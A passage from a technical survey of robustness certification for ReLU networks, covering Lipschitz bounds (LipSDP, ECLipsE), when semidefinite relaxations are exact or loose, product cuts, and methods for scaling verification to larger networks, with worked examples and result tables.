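Two other approaches keep the LipSDP bound. Chordal-LipSDP (*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, 2022) uses the zeros in the matrix to split the inequality into smaller ones and gives an identical bound. EP-LipSDP turns the matrix inequality into a penalty on an eigenvalue. According to Wang and colleagues, this form has the same optimum but needs much less memory, because simple gradient-type methods can solve it. However, the optimum can be hard to reach in practice. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) tested LipDiff, the algorithm from the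 paper that introduced this form, on random networks with 30 to 70 layers, and its bounds were always worse than the norm product.

### One layer at a time

Divide the large matrix by $L^2$ and absorb the factor into the multipliers. Taking Schur complements from the first layer onwards then gives a recursion that starts at $M_1=I$:

$$M_{k+1}=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kW_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top\Lambda_k,\qquad L^2=\sigma_{\max}\big(W_{\ell+1}M_{\ell+1}^{-1}W_{\ell+1}^\top\big),$$

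where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. As Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, explain, any diagonal multipliers that keep every $M_k$ positive definite give a valid bound. The norm product comes from one such choice, so the optimal LipSDP bound is never worse than the norm product.

*ECLipsE* (2024) chooses $\Lambda_k$ by solving a small semidefinite problem that involves only the weights of layers $k$ and $k+1$. Its running time grows linearly with depth, and its memory use stays constant. It solves the same problem as LipSDP when the network has one hidden layer, but its bound can be somewhat looser for deeper networks because it fixes each layer's multipliers without accounting for most of the later layers.

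ECLipsE-Fast avoids semidefinite problems altogether. It uses the formula

$$\Lambda_k=\frac{c}{\sigma_{\max}(W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top)}\,I$$

with $c=1$. Syed and Hu point out that any $c$ between 0 and 2 is valid and that the best value depends on the network. The two small examples show how much it can matter. With $c=1$, the bound is 1.41 for the absolute value and 2 for the other network. With $c=1.9$, the first falls to 1.03, close to the true value, but the second rises to 4.59. Since each evaluation takes little time, one can try many values and keep the smallest bound.

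They also derive formulas that give every neuron its own multiplier, computed either from the row sums of $W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top$ or by treating that matrix's diagonal separately. In most of their tests, the best formula reduced the ECLipsE-Fast bound by about 3–9%.

| Network | ECLipsE-Fast | Best closed formula |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 100 neurons | 18.79 | 17.32 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 400 neurons | 19.92 | 18.92 |
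| Random, 50 layers of 100 neurons | 39.53 | 37.43 |
| Random, 100 layers of 100 neurons | 74.57 | 67.64 |

Even the norm product improves if we rescale the neurons first. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes the norms but not the function. For an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons, Kuang and colleagues obtained a norm product of 26.78. Searching for the best rescaling reduced it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while ECLipsE reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Certified radii are inversely proportional to the bound, so they grow by 22% with rescaling and by 50% with ECLipsE. ECLipsE seems worth the five minutes if we compute the bound only once per network. Rescaling is more attractive inside a training loop, where the bound must be recomputed as the weights change.

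### Bounds for part of the input space

Xu and Sivaranjani use the layer-by-layer recursion to bound the constant on a ball around a given input, a compromise between one input and all inputs. The constants for the earlier layers limit how far each neuron's input can move as the network's input varies over the ball, which narrows the range of the neuron's slope. A ReLU's slope is 1 if it stays on and 0 if it stays off. In the second example, any interval that excludes zero fixes both slopes and gives the true constant of 1.

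They compared methods on random networks with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons, with a limit of 60 minutes. LipSDP exceeded the limit on the whole network, so they split the network into pieces of 10 layers and ran LipSDP on three processors. Their most accurate variant took a similar time or less on one processor, and its bounds were similarly tight in most cases. Where the network was nearly flat over the ball, the local bound was more than ten million times smaller than the global one. A global bound can't be that small, since the network may be steep elsewhere. On large regions, however, the local constant is close to the global one, so the extra computation is wasted.

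A local constant is valid only inside its ball. If the ball has radius 0.1 and the formula $m/(\sqrt2L)$ gives 0.21, we can certify only 0.1. A larger ball removes this cap but usually has a larger constant, so it is worth trying several balls and keeping the largest certified radius. Xu and Sivaranjani tried eight ball radii on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, and obtained an average certified radius 6.14 times as large as the norm product gave. Some of this gain comes from replacing the norm product with a semidefinite bound, rather than from working locally.

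### The cost of a mismatched norm

All these bounds use the Euclidean norm, but image benchmarks often let every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$. The corners of that box are at Euclidean distance $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ from its centre for $n$ inputs, so a Euclidean constant certifies the box only if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{m}{\sqrt{2n}\,L}.$$

For MNIST's 784 pixels, the radius of 0.21 in the first example shrinks by a factor of 28 to 0.0076, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white.

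The actual loss from this factor depends on the network. For the earlier linear example with weights $(3,4)$, the Euclidean constant of 5 converts to $5\sqrt2\approx7.07$, slightly above the true maximum-norm value of 7. With weights $(5,0)$, the converted value is the same but the true value is 5, so the conversion loses the full factor of $\sqrt2$. In $n$ dimensions, the loss reaches a factor of $\sqrt n$ when the score depends on a single input, and there is no loss when it depends equally on all of them. Methods that work with the box directly, such as the relaxations of the previous section, are therefore better for a box of pixel changes.

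## Where network bounds are exact and where they become loose

A semidefinite relaxation gives the true worst-case margin if and only if one of its optimal solutions describes a real run of the network. The solution matrix $P$ then has rank one, so $P=vv^\top$ and we can read the worst input off $v$. We described a general $P$ earlier as the average products of a random vector's entries, and rank one means that this vector does not vary. Papers usually describe this geometrically, representing the constant 1, each input and each neuron output by a vector, so that $P$ holds the inner products. They call a solution collinear if all these vectors lie on one line.

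Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, also requires the rank-one solution to be the only optimal one. If there are several optimal solutions, the bound is still exact, but an interior-point solver returns a mixture of them, and recovering the worst input from a mixture is usually hard.

### One neuron

Azuma and colleagues prove that the relaxation is exact for a single neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b)$ on an interval if the interval's centre is at least $-b$, which means the neuron is on, or exactly at its threshold, at the centre.

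This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Let the neuron's input $s$ range over an interval with centre $c$ and half-width $r$. Maximising the one-neuron formula from the section on quadratic relaxations, $\tfrac12\mathbb E[s]+\tfrac12\sqrt{\mathbb E[s^2]}$, over this interval gives

$$\text{bound}=\begin{cases}c+r&\text{if }c\ge-r/2,\\ r^2/(4|c|)&\text{if }c<-r/2.\end{cases}$$

For inputs from $-3$ to 1, the bound is exact, although the neuron is off at the centre. For inputs from $-5$ to 1, the bound is 1.125, while the true maximum is 1. For inputs from $-3$ to $-1$, the bound is 0.125, although the neuron is always off. Adding the triangle constraint makes the bound exact in all three cases.

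### One hidden layer

For a box of inputs, Azuma and colleagues prove that the bound is exact when the weight matrix is the identity and every neuron meets the one-neuron condition. Each neuron then has its own input, so the problem splits into separate one-neuron problems.

*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* allows each unstable neuron to share inputs with at most one other. It uses a larger, order-2 relaxation, whose multipliers can be squares of linear expressions as well as constants. For the neuron with inputs from $-5$ to 1, we can multiply $1-s\ge0$ by $z^2$. Since $z^2s=z^3$, the average of $z^3$ is at most the average of $z^2$. Multiplying $z\ge0$ by squares gives $\mathbb E[z^2]^2\le\mathbb E[z]\,\mathbb E[z^3]$. Together these imply $\mathbb E[z^2]\le\mathbb E[z]$, and hence $\mathbb E[z]\le1$, which is the exact bound.

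If two neurons share inputs, the theorem also requires that their weights on the shared inputs be parallel, and that each neuron's private inputs be able to switch it on and off for any values of the shared inputs. It also places a condition on the objective. The pair $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+y)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2+y)$, with all three inputs between $-1$ and $1$, meets the conditions on the weights. The two-neuron example from the section on quadratic relaxations does not, because its neurons share both inputs, with non-parallel weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. In a fully connected layer no neuron has private inputs, so the theorem applies only if at most one neuron is unstable.

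For an ellipsoid of inputs, the relaxation of a network with one hidden layer is not always exact, although Azuma and colleagues state that it is. An interval is a one-dimensional ellipsoid, so the neuron with inputs from $-5$ to 1 is a counterexample. The statement is still false if every neuron is required to be on or at its threshold at the centre. A counterexample is the unit disc with three neurons without biases, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. The sum of the three outputs never exceeds 1, but the relaxation allows a random input that points in every direction with equal probability, for which each $\mathbb E[s_j^2]$ is $\tfrac12$ and the sum reaches $3/(2\sqrt2)\approx1.06$. The proof fails because it writes the input vectors as combinations of the output vectors, with coefficients that depend on the outputs, and then changes the outputs while keeping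 the coefficients fixed.

### Zhang's hyperbola

Zhang studies the size of the smallest input change that produces a given effect. In the usual attack problem, the effect is that a rival class outscores the correct one. Zhang's theorems concern a restricted version, in which the hidden layer's output must come within a distance $\rho$ of a chosen target $\hat z$.

For one neuron, let the unit vector $e$ represent the constant 1, and let the vectors $x$ and $z$ represent the input and the output. The ReLU conditions place $z$ in a ball that has the segment from 0 to $x$ as a diameter. If the target $\hat z e$ is outside this ball, its distance from the ball is $\|\hat ze-x/2\|-\|x/2\|$. This difference between two distances must be at most $\rho$, so the boundary of the allowed region for $x$ is a hyperbola whose axis is the line through $e$. The relaxation finds the point of this region closest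 to the original input $\hat xe$, and it is exact when that point lies on the axis. When the original input is far outside the region, the closest point may lie off the axis, where it does not correspond to any real input.

Suppose the original input is $-1$ and the target output is 1. The relaxation is exact for $\rho<0.5$ and for $\rho\ge1$, and loose in between. At $\rho=0.7$ the output must be at least 0.3, so the input must move from $-1$ to 0.3, a distance of 1.3. The relaxation mixes the inputs 0.72 and $-0.68$ in equal parts and gives 1.24, which is still a valid lower bound on the distance.

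For a full hidden layer with weight matrix $W$, the relaxation is exact if the original input already meets the target, or if

$$\rho<\frac{\hat z_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)}\quad\text{and}\quad\|W\hat x-\hat z\|_\infty<\frac{\hat z_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa},\qquad\kappa=\|W\|^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty ,$$

where $\hat z_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of the target. So every neuron must be on at the target, with room to spare, and the original input must not be too far away. If the rows of $W$ are perpendicular and have length 1, then $\kappa=1$ and $\rho$ must be below a quarter of $\hat z_{\min}$. The inverse exists only if there are no more neurons than inputs.

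These conditions exclude the usual attack problem, which corresponds to an infinitely large $\rho$ and a target infinitely far away. The tightness result for one hidden layer therefore applies only to the restricted problem, so it does not conflict with the gap in the two-neuron example.

Zhang tested the restricted problem on the first layers of a convolutional network for MNIST, with 1,000 instances for each setting. A solution counted as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest. The success rate reached 100% with one layer but was 0% with two or more, apart from trivial cases in which no input change was needed.

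### A second layer that computes nothing new

Zhang uses the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(s))$ to explain why the relaxation is loose for several layers. This network computes the same function as a single ReLU, but its relaxation is different because the first neuron's output can vary in the solution, just as the input can.

For $s$ between $-3$ and 1, one layer gives the exact maximum of 1, but two layers give 1.125. The relaxation reaches this value with two equally likely outcomes:

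| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input $s$ | 1.73 | $-1.73$ | 0 |
| First output $z_1$ | 2.05 | $-0.55$ | 0.75 |
| Second output $z_2$ | 1.77 | 0.48 | 1.125 |

Bounds on the intermediate value can remove this looseness. If we know that $z_1$ lies between 0 and 1, we can add $\mathbb E[z_1^2]\le\mathbb E[z_1]$, which the solution in the table violates, and the bound returns to 1. If we know only that $z_1$ lies between 0 and 3, the corresponding condition is $\mathbb E[z_1^2]\le3\,\mathbb E[z_1]$. The solution in the table satisfies it, so the bound stays at 1.125.

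### Five causes of looseness and how to recognise them

When neurons are treated separately, the triangle is the tightest convex region for each one. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) report in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* that Salman and co-authors showed in 2019 that even the best layer-by-layer relaxation of this kind leaves a substantial gap. Salman and co-authors call this limit a convex relaxation barrier in their paper's title. In the two-neuron example, no choice of slopes for the linear bounds gives a bound below 3. We can recognise the barrier when tuning the slopes no longer improves the bound, but adding a constraint that links two neurons lowers it.

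For an unstable neuron whose input lies between $\ell$ and $h$, the top of the triangle at $s=0$ is $-\ell h/(h-\ell)$ above the true output. This gap is 1 for limits of $-2$ and 2, but less than 0.1 for limits of $-0.1$ and 2. The sum of these gaps, weighted by the outgoing weights, is therefore a better measure of looseness than the number of unstable neurons. Chiu and colleagues note in their 2026 paper on affine images that this number grows rapidly with the perturbation radius, which makes linear relaxations increasingly loose.

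Bounds can loosen with depth because the relaxation passes each layer values that the previous layer can't actually produce, as in the table above. To check for this in a particular network, we can bound the outputs of the first layer, then of the first two layers, and so on, and divide each bound by the largest value found by sampling. If the error is compounding, this ratio rises from layer to layer.

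*A larger perturbation set.* Most fast methods derive their linear bounds for a box, even when the allowed changes form a ball. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, show that this can make a bound up to $\sqrt n$ times looser for $n$ inputs. Take the sum of 100 neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ on the unit ball. Its true maximum is 10, and

$$\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)=\tfrac12\sum_ix_i+\tfrac12\sum_i|x_i| .$$

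Over the ball, each of the two terms is at most 5, and the total of 10 is exact. A method that instead bounds the second term over the surrounding box gets 50, for a total of 55. In general, SDP-CROWN computes bounds over the ball by keeping the slopes of the linear bound and using a semidefinite argument to recompute its constant term.

The same loss can return in later layers, because a weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in an axis-aligned one. For an ellipse with half-axes of 10 and 1, tilted by 45 degrees, the enclosing ellipse is a disc of radius 10, which is ten times too wide in the narrow direction. Comparing the bound for the ball with the bound for the box around it can reveal this kind of loss. If the two are almost equal in a high-dimensional problem, the method is probably not using the shape of the ball.

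*Wide intermediate bounds.* The two-layer example was exact with a bound of 1 on $z_1$ and loose with a bound of 3. A sign of wide bounds in a real network is that sampled inputs use only a small part of the range allowed for each neuron. Semidefinite relaxations need tight intermediate bounds, but Chiu and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that these relaxations take too much computation to produce those bounds themselves. They usually have to rely on looser bounds from a faster method.

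### What product cuts remove

The semidefinite bound of 2.41 for the two-neuron example comes from a solution in which the first neuron returns 1.71 at $x=(1,1)$, where its input is 2. A real ReLU never returns less than its input. Here the output minus the input, $r_1=z_1-s_1$, is $-0.29$, offset by 0.71 in the other outcome. The triangle constraint does not exclude this solution because it only limits the output from above.

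We can exclude it by multiplying $r_1$ by a factor that is large in the false outcome and small in the other. We use $1+x_2$, which is 2 when $x_2=1$ and 0 when $x_2=-1$. In a real network $(1+x_2)r_1$ is never negative, but its average in the solution is $-0.29$. Adding the cuts $(1+x_2)r_1\ge0$ and $(1-x_2)r_2\ge0$ lowers the bound from 2.41 to $\sqrt{10}-1\approx2.16$. The cut $r_1r_2\ge0$ from the section on quadratic relaxations lowered it only to 2.31.

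Multiplying any two linear inequalities that hold for the network, including the box limits and the triangle constraints, gives such a product. In this example, adding all the remaining products leaves the bound at 2.16, because the solution with that value already satisfies them. The true maximum is 2, so products of pairs do not always make the bound exact.

There are also many of these cuts, since each is a product of two inequalities. With three inequalities per neuron, a layer of 100 unstable neurons gives 44,850 products. Boyer and colleagues describe a relaxation that includes only a chosen percentage of the cuts, selected by a heuristic. They note that when each image requires one semidefinite problem per rival class, computing time limits the number of cuts, so the bounds are weaker.

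### An exact convex problem that nobody can solve quickly

To build the exact convex problem mentioned earlier, Brown and colleagues describe each neuron by $z_j$ and $r_j$ and turn every inequality into an equation by adding a nonnegative slack variable. For each linear equation $a^\top y=b$, they impose two conditions on the random vector $y$:

$$\mathbb E[a^\top y]=b,\qquad\mathbb E[(a^\top y)^2]=b^2 .$$

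Together these conditions give $a^\top y$ zero variance, so the equation holds in every outcome, not only on average. The same argument works for an ordinary semidefinite relaxation. The equations that connect one layer to the next therefore never cause the gap, as long as we impose both conditions.

The remaining requirement is that every entry of $y$ be nonnegative in every outcome. A matrix of average products that meets this requirement is called completely positive, and requiring the matrix to be completely positive makes the problem exact, as explained earlier. Brown and colleagues also prove that their formulation is minimal, meaning that it would misrepresent the network if any constraint were removed. All the difficulty is in the completely positive condition, because the other constraints are linear.

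The usual replacement for complete positivity requires $P$ to have no negative eigenvalues or entries. The two conditions are equivalent for matrices of order up to 4. For larger matrices the replacement is weaker, and a slack variable can be negative in one outcome if other outcomes compensate. Parrilo's hierarchy gives a sequence of tighter conditions that approach the exact one. A semidefinite solver can handle each of them, but the problems grow quickly from one level to the next.

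### Do the proved factors carry over to networks?

The proofs of the tightness factors for boxes and ellipsoids work by rounding the relaxed solution to an actual perturbation and showing that little is lost. We can still round the input to a network, but the rounded input then determines the neuron outputs, which may be far from their relaxed values.

For networks with one hidden layer, some bounds on the gradient are loose by at most a constant factor. LipSDP lets each ReLU's slope vary independently between 0 and 1, a box of half-width $\tfrac12$ around $\tfrac12$. Changing one slope changes the semidefinite constraint by a matrix of rank 2, so the matrix cube theorem applies. If LipSDP cannot certify a value $L$, then the network's sensitivity $\|W_2SW_1\|$ exceeds $L$ for some diagonal matrix of slopes $S$ in a box $\pi/2$ times as wide. This matrix has the form $S=\tfrac\pi2D-(\tfrac\pi4-\tfrac12)I$,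 where $D$ is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1. By the triangle inequality, the LipSDP bound is at most $\tfrac{3\pi}4-\tfrac12\approx1.86$ times the largest value of $\|W_2DW_1\|$ over all such $D$.

When each pixel can change separately, the relevant quantity is the largest sum of the absolute entries of the gradient. If the slopes are independent, finding it means maximising a sum of products $t_iu_j$ in which every $t_i$ and $u_j$ is 1 or $-1$. Grothendieck's inequality (1953) shows that the semidefinite relaxation of this problem gives a value less than 1.783 times the true maximum.

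Both constants compare the bound with the worst combination of independent slopes, not with the actual network. The section on sensitivity showed that the two can differ greatly, so the constants do not guarantee useful certificates. Raghunathan and colleagues tested a gradient bound of the second kind on two networks with one hidden layer. It left 35% of the test images uncertified on the network trained with it and 93% on a network trained with a linear relaxation. The lifted relaxation, which has no such constant, left 20% uncertified on both networks.

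For the worst-case margin itself, the lifted relaxation is within a constant factor of the true value when the hidden units' contributions cannot cancel. Suppose that a ReLU network with one hidden layer has no biases, that its output weights are all nonnegative, and that the input box is centred at zero. Each hidden unit with input $s_j$ outputs $\tfrac12s_j+\tfrac12|s_j|$. Applying Grothendieck's inequality to the absolute values shows that the relaxation is at most about 2.3 times the true maximum.

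Without these assumptions the ratio can be arbitrarily large. A single neuron with inputs from $-1.99$ to 0.01 has a maximum output of 0.01, but the semidefinite bound is 0.25. Adding the triangle constraint makes this bound exact, but the constraint is not always enough. If two identical neurons have inputs between $-1$ and $1$, the difference between their outputs is always 0, yet the relaxation allows a difference of 0.5 even with the triangle constraint, because one output can be high while the other is low. DeepSDP's condition on pairs of neurons forces the two outputs to be equal, which makes the bound exact in this case too.

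Froese and colleagues' hardness result from the first section implies that, unless P equals NP, no list of repairs can give a constant for every one-hidden-layer network in polynomial time. The same holds for deeper networks, because later layers can pass a nonnegative output on unchanged.

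## Making the bounds affordable for larger networks

For an MNIST network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 neurons, the lifted semidefinite relaxation uses a matrix of order 1,285, which has 826,255 distinct entries. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) took about 35 minutes on a six-core processor to solve the problem for one rival class. Each image has up to nine rival classes, and the average was 329 minutes per image, so 1,000 images would take 228 days. Raghunathan and colleagues reported 25 minutes for a network of the same design, so ratios within one paper are more informative than absolute times from different papers. The computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the network multiplies it by about eight.

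Some of this time is spent on conditions that hardly affect the bound. When Maleki and Adibi dropped the condition $z_j\ge s_j$ and one of the quadratic conditions, the average time fell from 329 to 152 minutes and the certified accuracy stayed at 88%. On one image, none of the nine bounds changed by more than 0.03%. But dropping $z_j\ge0$ as well reduced the certified accuracy to 42%, so one has to test which conditions can be dropped. In the two-neuron example from the section on quadratic relaxations, neither linear condition affects the bound, because the best multipliers for both are zero.

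### Splitting the matrix and removing neurons

The conditions of the relaxation involve only products within a layer or between neighbouring layers. We can therefore replace the large matrix with a smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, and require any two matrices that share a layer to agree on the entries for that layer. For a network with 784 inputs and nine hidden layers of 200 neurons, this replaces one matrix of order 2,585 with one of order 985 and eight of order 401.

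Splitting by itself does not loosen the bound. A theorem on matrix completion guarantees that blocks which overlap in this chain-like way, and have no negative eigenvalues, fit into a full matrix with no negative eigenvalues. However, we lose the option of adding facts about neurons in distant layers, which made DeepSDP considerably tighter.

Boyer and colleagues timed the undivided and split versions of the relaxation on a 64-core machine, using two nine-layer MNIST networks with 100 and 200 neurons per layer. The undivided version took 6,717 seconds per image on the smaller network and 48,817 on the larger. The split version, by Batten and co-authors, also leaves out inactive neurons and took 559 and 906 seconds.

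Deleting a neuron that stays off for every allowed input does not loosen the relaxation. If the matrix is undivided, neither does replacing a neuron that stays on with a linear expression in the previous layer's outputs. In a split matrix, however, this substitution creates products of neurons two or more layers apart, which no block contains. Boyer and colleagues bound these products with linear inequalities based on the ranges of the two factors, which loosens the relaxation.

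For their own method, removing the neurons that stay on cut the computing time by more than 60% when these neurons outnumbered the unstable ones by at least 1.5 to 1. The bound also worsened less when more neurons were stable. However, a larger perturbation set makes more neurons unstable, so removing neurons saves less time as certification gets harder.

### Solvers that avoid the full matrix

The times above are for interior-point solvers, which work with the whole matrix at every step. A low-rank solver instead writes $P=VV^\top$, where $V$ has only a few columns, which ensures that $P$ has no negative eigenvalues. With ten columns, the 500-neuron example needs 12,850 numbers instead of 826,255. But the problem is no longer convex in $V$, so the solver may stop at a point that is not optimal, and the value there may not be an upper bound on the margin.

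First-order solvers use only gradients and usually adjust the multipliers. Maleki and Adibi credit Dathathri and co-authors with a first-order solver that reduces both memory and computation. Each step takes little computation, but these solvers need many steps. The final multipliers may also satisfy the matrix inequality only approximately, so the bound needs a correction before we can rely on it.

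In their SDP-CROWN experiments, Chiu and colleagues ran a low-rank solver from 2023 on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, allowing input changes of Euclidean length up to 1. It certified 53% of 200 images in about 0.3 hours per image, while 54% survived an attack. The solver was too slow for the eight larger networks in the test.

The 53% figure is doubtful, though. Chiu and colleagues reused this network and radius in their 2026 paper on affine images, where the attack failed on only 50.5% of the images. If the weights and images were the same, the later attack refutes the certificates for at least five of the 200 images.

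### One programme for all classes

With 100 classes, the joint programme by Boyer and colleagues, in which the solver also chooses the rival, replaces 99 separate ones. If $\beta_j$ is 1 for the chosen rival and 0 for the others, the objective is

$$\sum_j\beta_j\,s_j-s_{\text{true}},$$

where $s_j$ is the score of class $j$. The relaxation adds the products of $\beta_j$ with the last hidden layer to the matrix. Before solving, we can delete any rival whose score always stays below another rival's score.

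With the same conditions on the network, the joint bound is never lower than the worst of the separate bounds, because the solution for any one rival, with its $\beta_j$ set to 1, is also a solution of the joint problem with the same value. Any gain in certified accuracy must therefore come from using the saved time to tighten the relaxation. Boyer and colleagues use that time to add product cuts. They include all of the cuts on two networks and 60% on the third, while the older method with separate programmes included 10%.

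| Network and allowed change per input | Joint programme | Separate, 10% of cuts | Separate, no product cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons per layer, 0.026 | 25 of 96, 5,896 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s | 41 of 96, 559 s |
| MNIST, 200 neurons per layer, 0.015 | 71 of 100, 5,054 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s | 56 of 100, 906 s |
| CIFAR-100, 0.001 | 121 of 139, 2,091 s | 92,776 s for one image | 72,136 s for one image |

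The entries give the number of correctly classified images that each method certified and its average time per image. On the smaller MNIST network, the joint method certified fewer images and took longer. Boyer and colleagues attribute the lower count to their removal of neurons that stay on, which relaxes some of the constraints. On the larger network, the joint method certified 15 more images than either alternative, but took more than five times as long as the separate programmes without cuts. Including 10% of the cuts in the separate programmes took extra time but did not increase the number of certified images on either network.

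The joint programme is much more attractive with 100 classes, where it was about 34 times as fast as the quickest alternative, judging by a single image. The number of separate programmes grows linearly with the number of classes, increasing 11-fold from 10 to 100 classes, although Boyer and colleagues describe the time to solve them as growing exponentially. The rest of the increase in the table arises because each programme took longer on the CIFAR-100 network, about 730 seconds instead of 100, assuming one programme for every rival class.

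### Small cones instead of one large matrix

Maleki and colleagues start from the triangle relaxation, add variables for a few selected products, and restrict those variables with second-order cone constraints. This avoids the large matrix. For one hidden layer without biases, the construction has five steps.

1. Impose the triangle relaxation for every unstable neuron.
2. Choose some pairs of an input $x_i$ and a neuron output $z_j$. Let $\eta_{ij}$ stand for the product $x_iz_j$, $\xi_i$ for $x_i^2$ and $\zeta_j$ for $z_j^2$. The box gives $\xi_i\le(l_i+u_i)x_i-l_iu_i$.
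3. Bound each product using the ranges of its factors. If $x_i$ lies between $l$ and $u$, and $z_j$ between 0 and $h$, then multiplying nonnegative factors such as $u-x_i$ and $z_j$ gives
$$l z_j\le\eta_{ij}\le u z_j,\qquad uz_j+hx_i-uh\le\eta_{ij}\le lz_j+hx_i-lh .$$
These four inequalities are called the McCormick envelope.
4. Require $x_i^2\le\xi_i$, $z_j^2\le\zeta_j$ and $\eta_{ij}^2\le\xi_i\zeta_j$. The last condition keeps a 2-by-2 part of the large matrix free of negative eigenvalues, and it is equivalent to the cone constraint $\|(2\eta_{ij},\,\xi_i-\zeta_j)\|_2\le\xi_i+\zeta_j$.
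5. Write the ReLU equation $z_j^2=z_js_j$ as
$$\zeta_j=\sum_{i\text{ chosen}}W_{ji}\eta_{ij}+r_j ,$$
where $r_j$ replaces all the products that we did not choose and may take any value in an interval computed from the ranges.

If we lift $Q$ products in a network with $N$ inputs and neurons, the number of variables is proportional to $N+Q$ instead of $N^2$. Adding products never loosens the bound, as long as the ranges stay the same.

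In the two-neuron example, there are four products of an input and a neuron. If we lift them all, the envelopes include $\eta_{11}\le z_1$ and $\eta_{21}\le2+2x_2-z_1$. Since $\zeta_1=\eta_{11}+\eta_{21}$, adding them gives

$$z_1^2\le\zeta_1\le2+2x_2,\qquad\text{and similarly}\qquad z_2^2\le\zeta_2\le2-2x_2 .$$

The two squares therefore add up to at most 4, so $z_1+z_2\le2\sqrt2\approx2.83$. The relaxation attains this value at $x=(1,0)$ with $z_1=z_2=\sqrt2$. The bound lies between the triangle bound of 3 and the semidefinite bound of 2.41, but it exceeds 2.5, so it does not certify the example.

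The hierarchy also allows products of two neurons in the same layer, and of two inputs or two neurons in the previous layer. These products can never lower the bound, though Maleki and colleagues say only that they may leave it unchanged. The variable for such a product appears only in its own envelope and its own 2-by-2 condition, and setting it to the true product of its factors always satisfies both. Only the products in step 5 can lower the bound. In the experiments, the budget for each hidden layer was 16 products between neighbouring layers and 16 of the other kinds, so half of it had no effect on the bound.

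Maleki and colleagues choose the products between neighbouring layers by scoring each pair. They calculate the score by multiplying together the neuron's estimated influence on the margin, the size of the connecting weight, the width of the input's range and the neuron's largest output. They repeat the selection for every image and rival. The table shows their results on the 500-neuron MNIST network when each pixel can change by 0.1.

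| Method | Certified accuracy | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12.31% | not reported |
| Small cones | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Full semidefinite | 86.15% | 328.98 |
| Survived an attack | 90.00% | not reported |

The cone method is about 1,000 times as fast as the semidefinite method but fails to certify about a third of the images that the semidefinite method certifies. Its gain of 40 percentage points over the linear method is harder to interpret, because it lifts at most 16 of the network's 392,000 input–neuron products, which seems too few to explain it. Some of the gain may come from solving the linear part of the problem to optimality, which Wong and Kolter's fast linear method does not do. Results for linear methods on networks of this design also vary widely, from 3% in Raghunathan and colleagues' test to 42% in Maleki and Adibi's, whereas all three papers report between 80%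 and 88% for the semidefinite method.

### Using expensive methods only where needed

A cascade tries a cheap method first and uses a more expensive one only if the first bound is inconclusive. All the bounds are valid, so one success is enough, and the cascade certifies at least as many images as its last method would alone. If the first method takes time $T_1$ and certifies a share $p$ of the images, and the second takes $T_2$, the average time is

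$$T_1+(1-p)\,T_2 .$$

Maleki and Adibi combined the linear and semidefinite methods in this way. On the 500-neuron network, the linear method certified 42% of the images, which cut the average time from 329 to 191 minutes. On a network trained with a linear bound, it certified 82%, and the time fell to 59 minutes. Both times are exactly what the formula gives if we ignore $T_1$, so they rest on the assumption that the difficult images take no longer than average in the semidefinite stage.

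Maleki and colleagues apply the cascade to each rival separately. If the linear method excludes eight of an image's nine rivals, only the ninth needs the semidefinite method. The procedure also stops as soon as the last method fails to exclude a rival, since the image can then no longer be certified. All the versions below keep the certified accuracy of 86.15%.

| Procedure | Minutes per image |
|---|---|
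| Semidefinite method for every rival | 328.98 |
| By image: linear, then reduced semidefinite | 168.33 |
| By image: cones, then reduced semidefinite | 91.86 |
| By rival: linear, cones, then full semidefinite | 70.61 |
| By rival: linear, cones, then reduced semidefinite | 45.06 |

The reduced version omits conditions that barely tighten the bound on a sample of images. Two procedures use both cones and the reduced version, and the one that works by rival takes half as long as the other. Even so, 1,000 images would take about a month on the same processor.

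### Semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation

Bound propagation handles much larger networks because it never solves a general optimisation problem. It places one straight line above each ReLU and one below it. Starting from the margin, it replaces the last layer's outputs with these lines, which gives a linear function of the previous layer, and repeats this back to the input. A formula then gives the worst case of the resulting linear function over a box or ball of inputs. The computation is similar to a backward pass through the network and runs quickly on graphics processors.

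A popular version, α-CROWN, uses the upper edge of the triangle as the line above and optimises the slope of the line below by gradient steps. When the bound is inconclusive, α,β-CROWN adds branch and bound. It splits the problem into two cases, with a chosen unstable neuron on in one and off in the other, bounds each case, and repeats if necessary. Given unlimited time and memory, it settles every case, but $U$ unstable neurons can lead to $2^U$ cases.

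As described earlier, SDP-CROWN tightens the constant term of such a linear bound when the input changes fill a Euclidean ball. Suppose that the inputs $s$ of a layer of neurons lie within distance $\rho$ of a centre $\hat s$. For any slopes $g$ and any $\lambda>0$, Chiu and colleagues' theorem, restated as an upper bound, is

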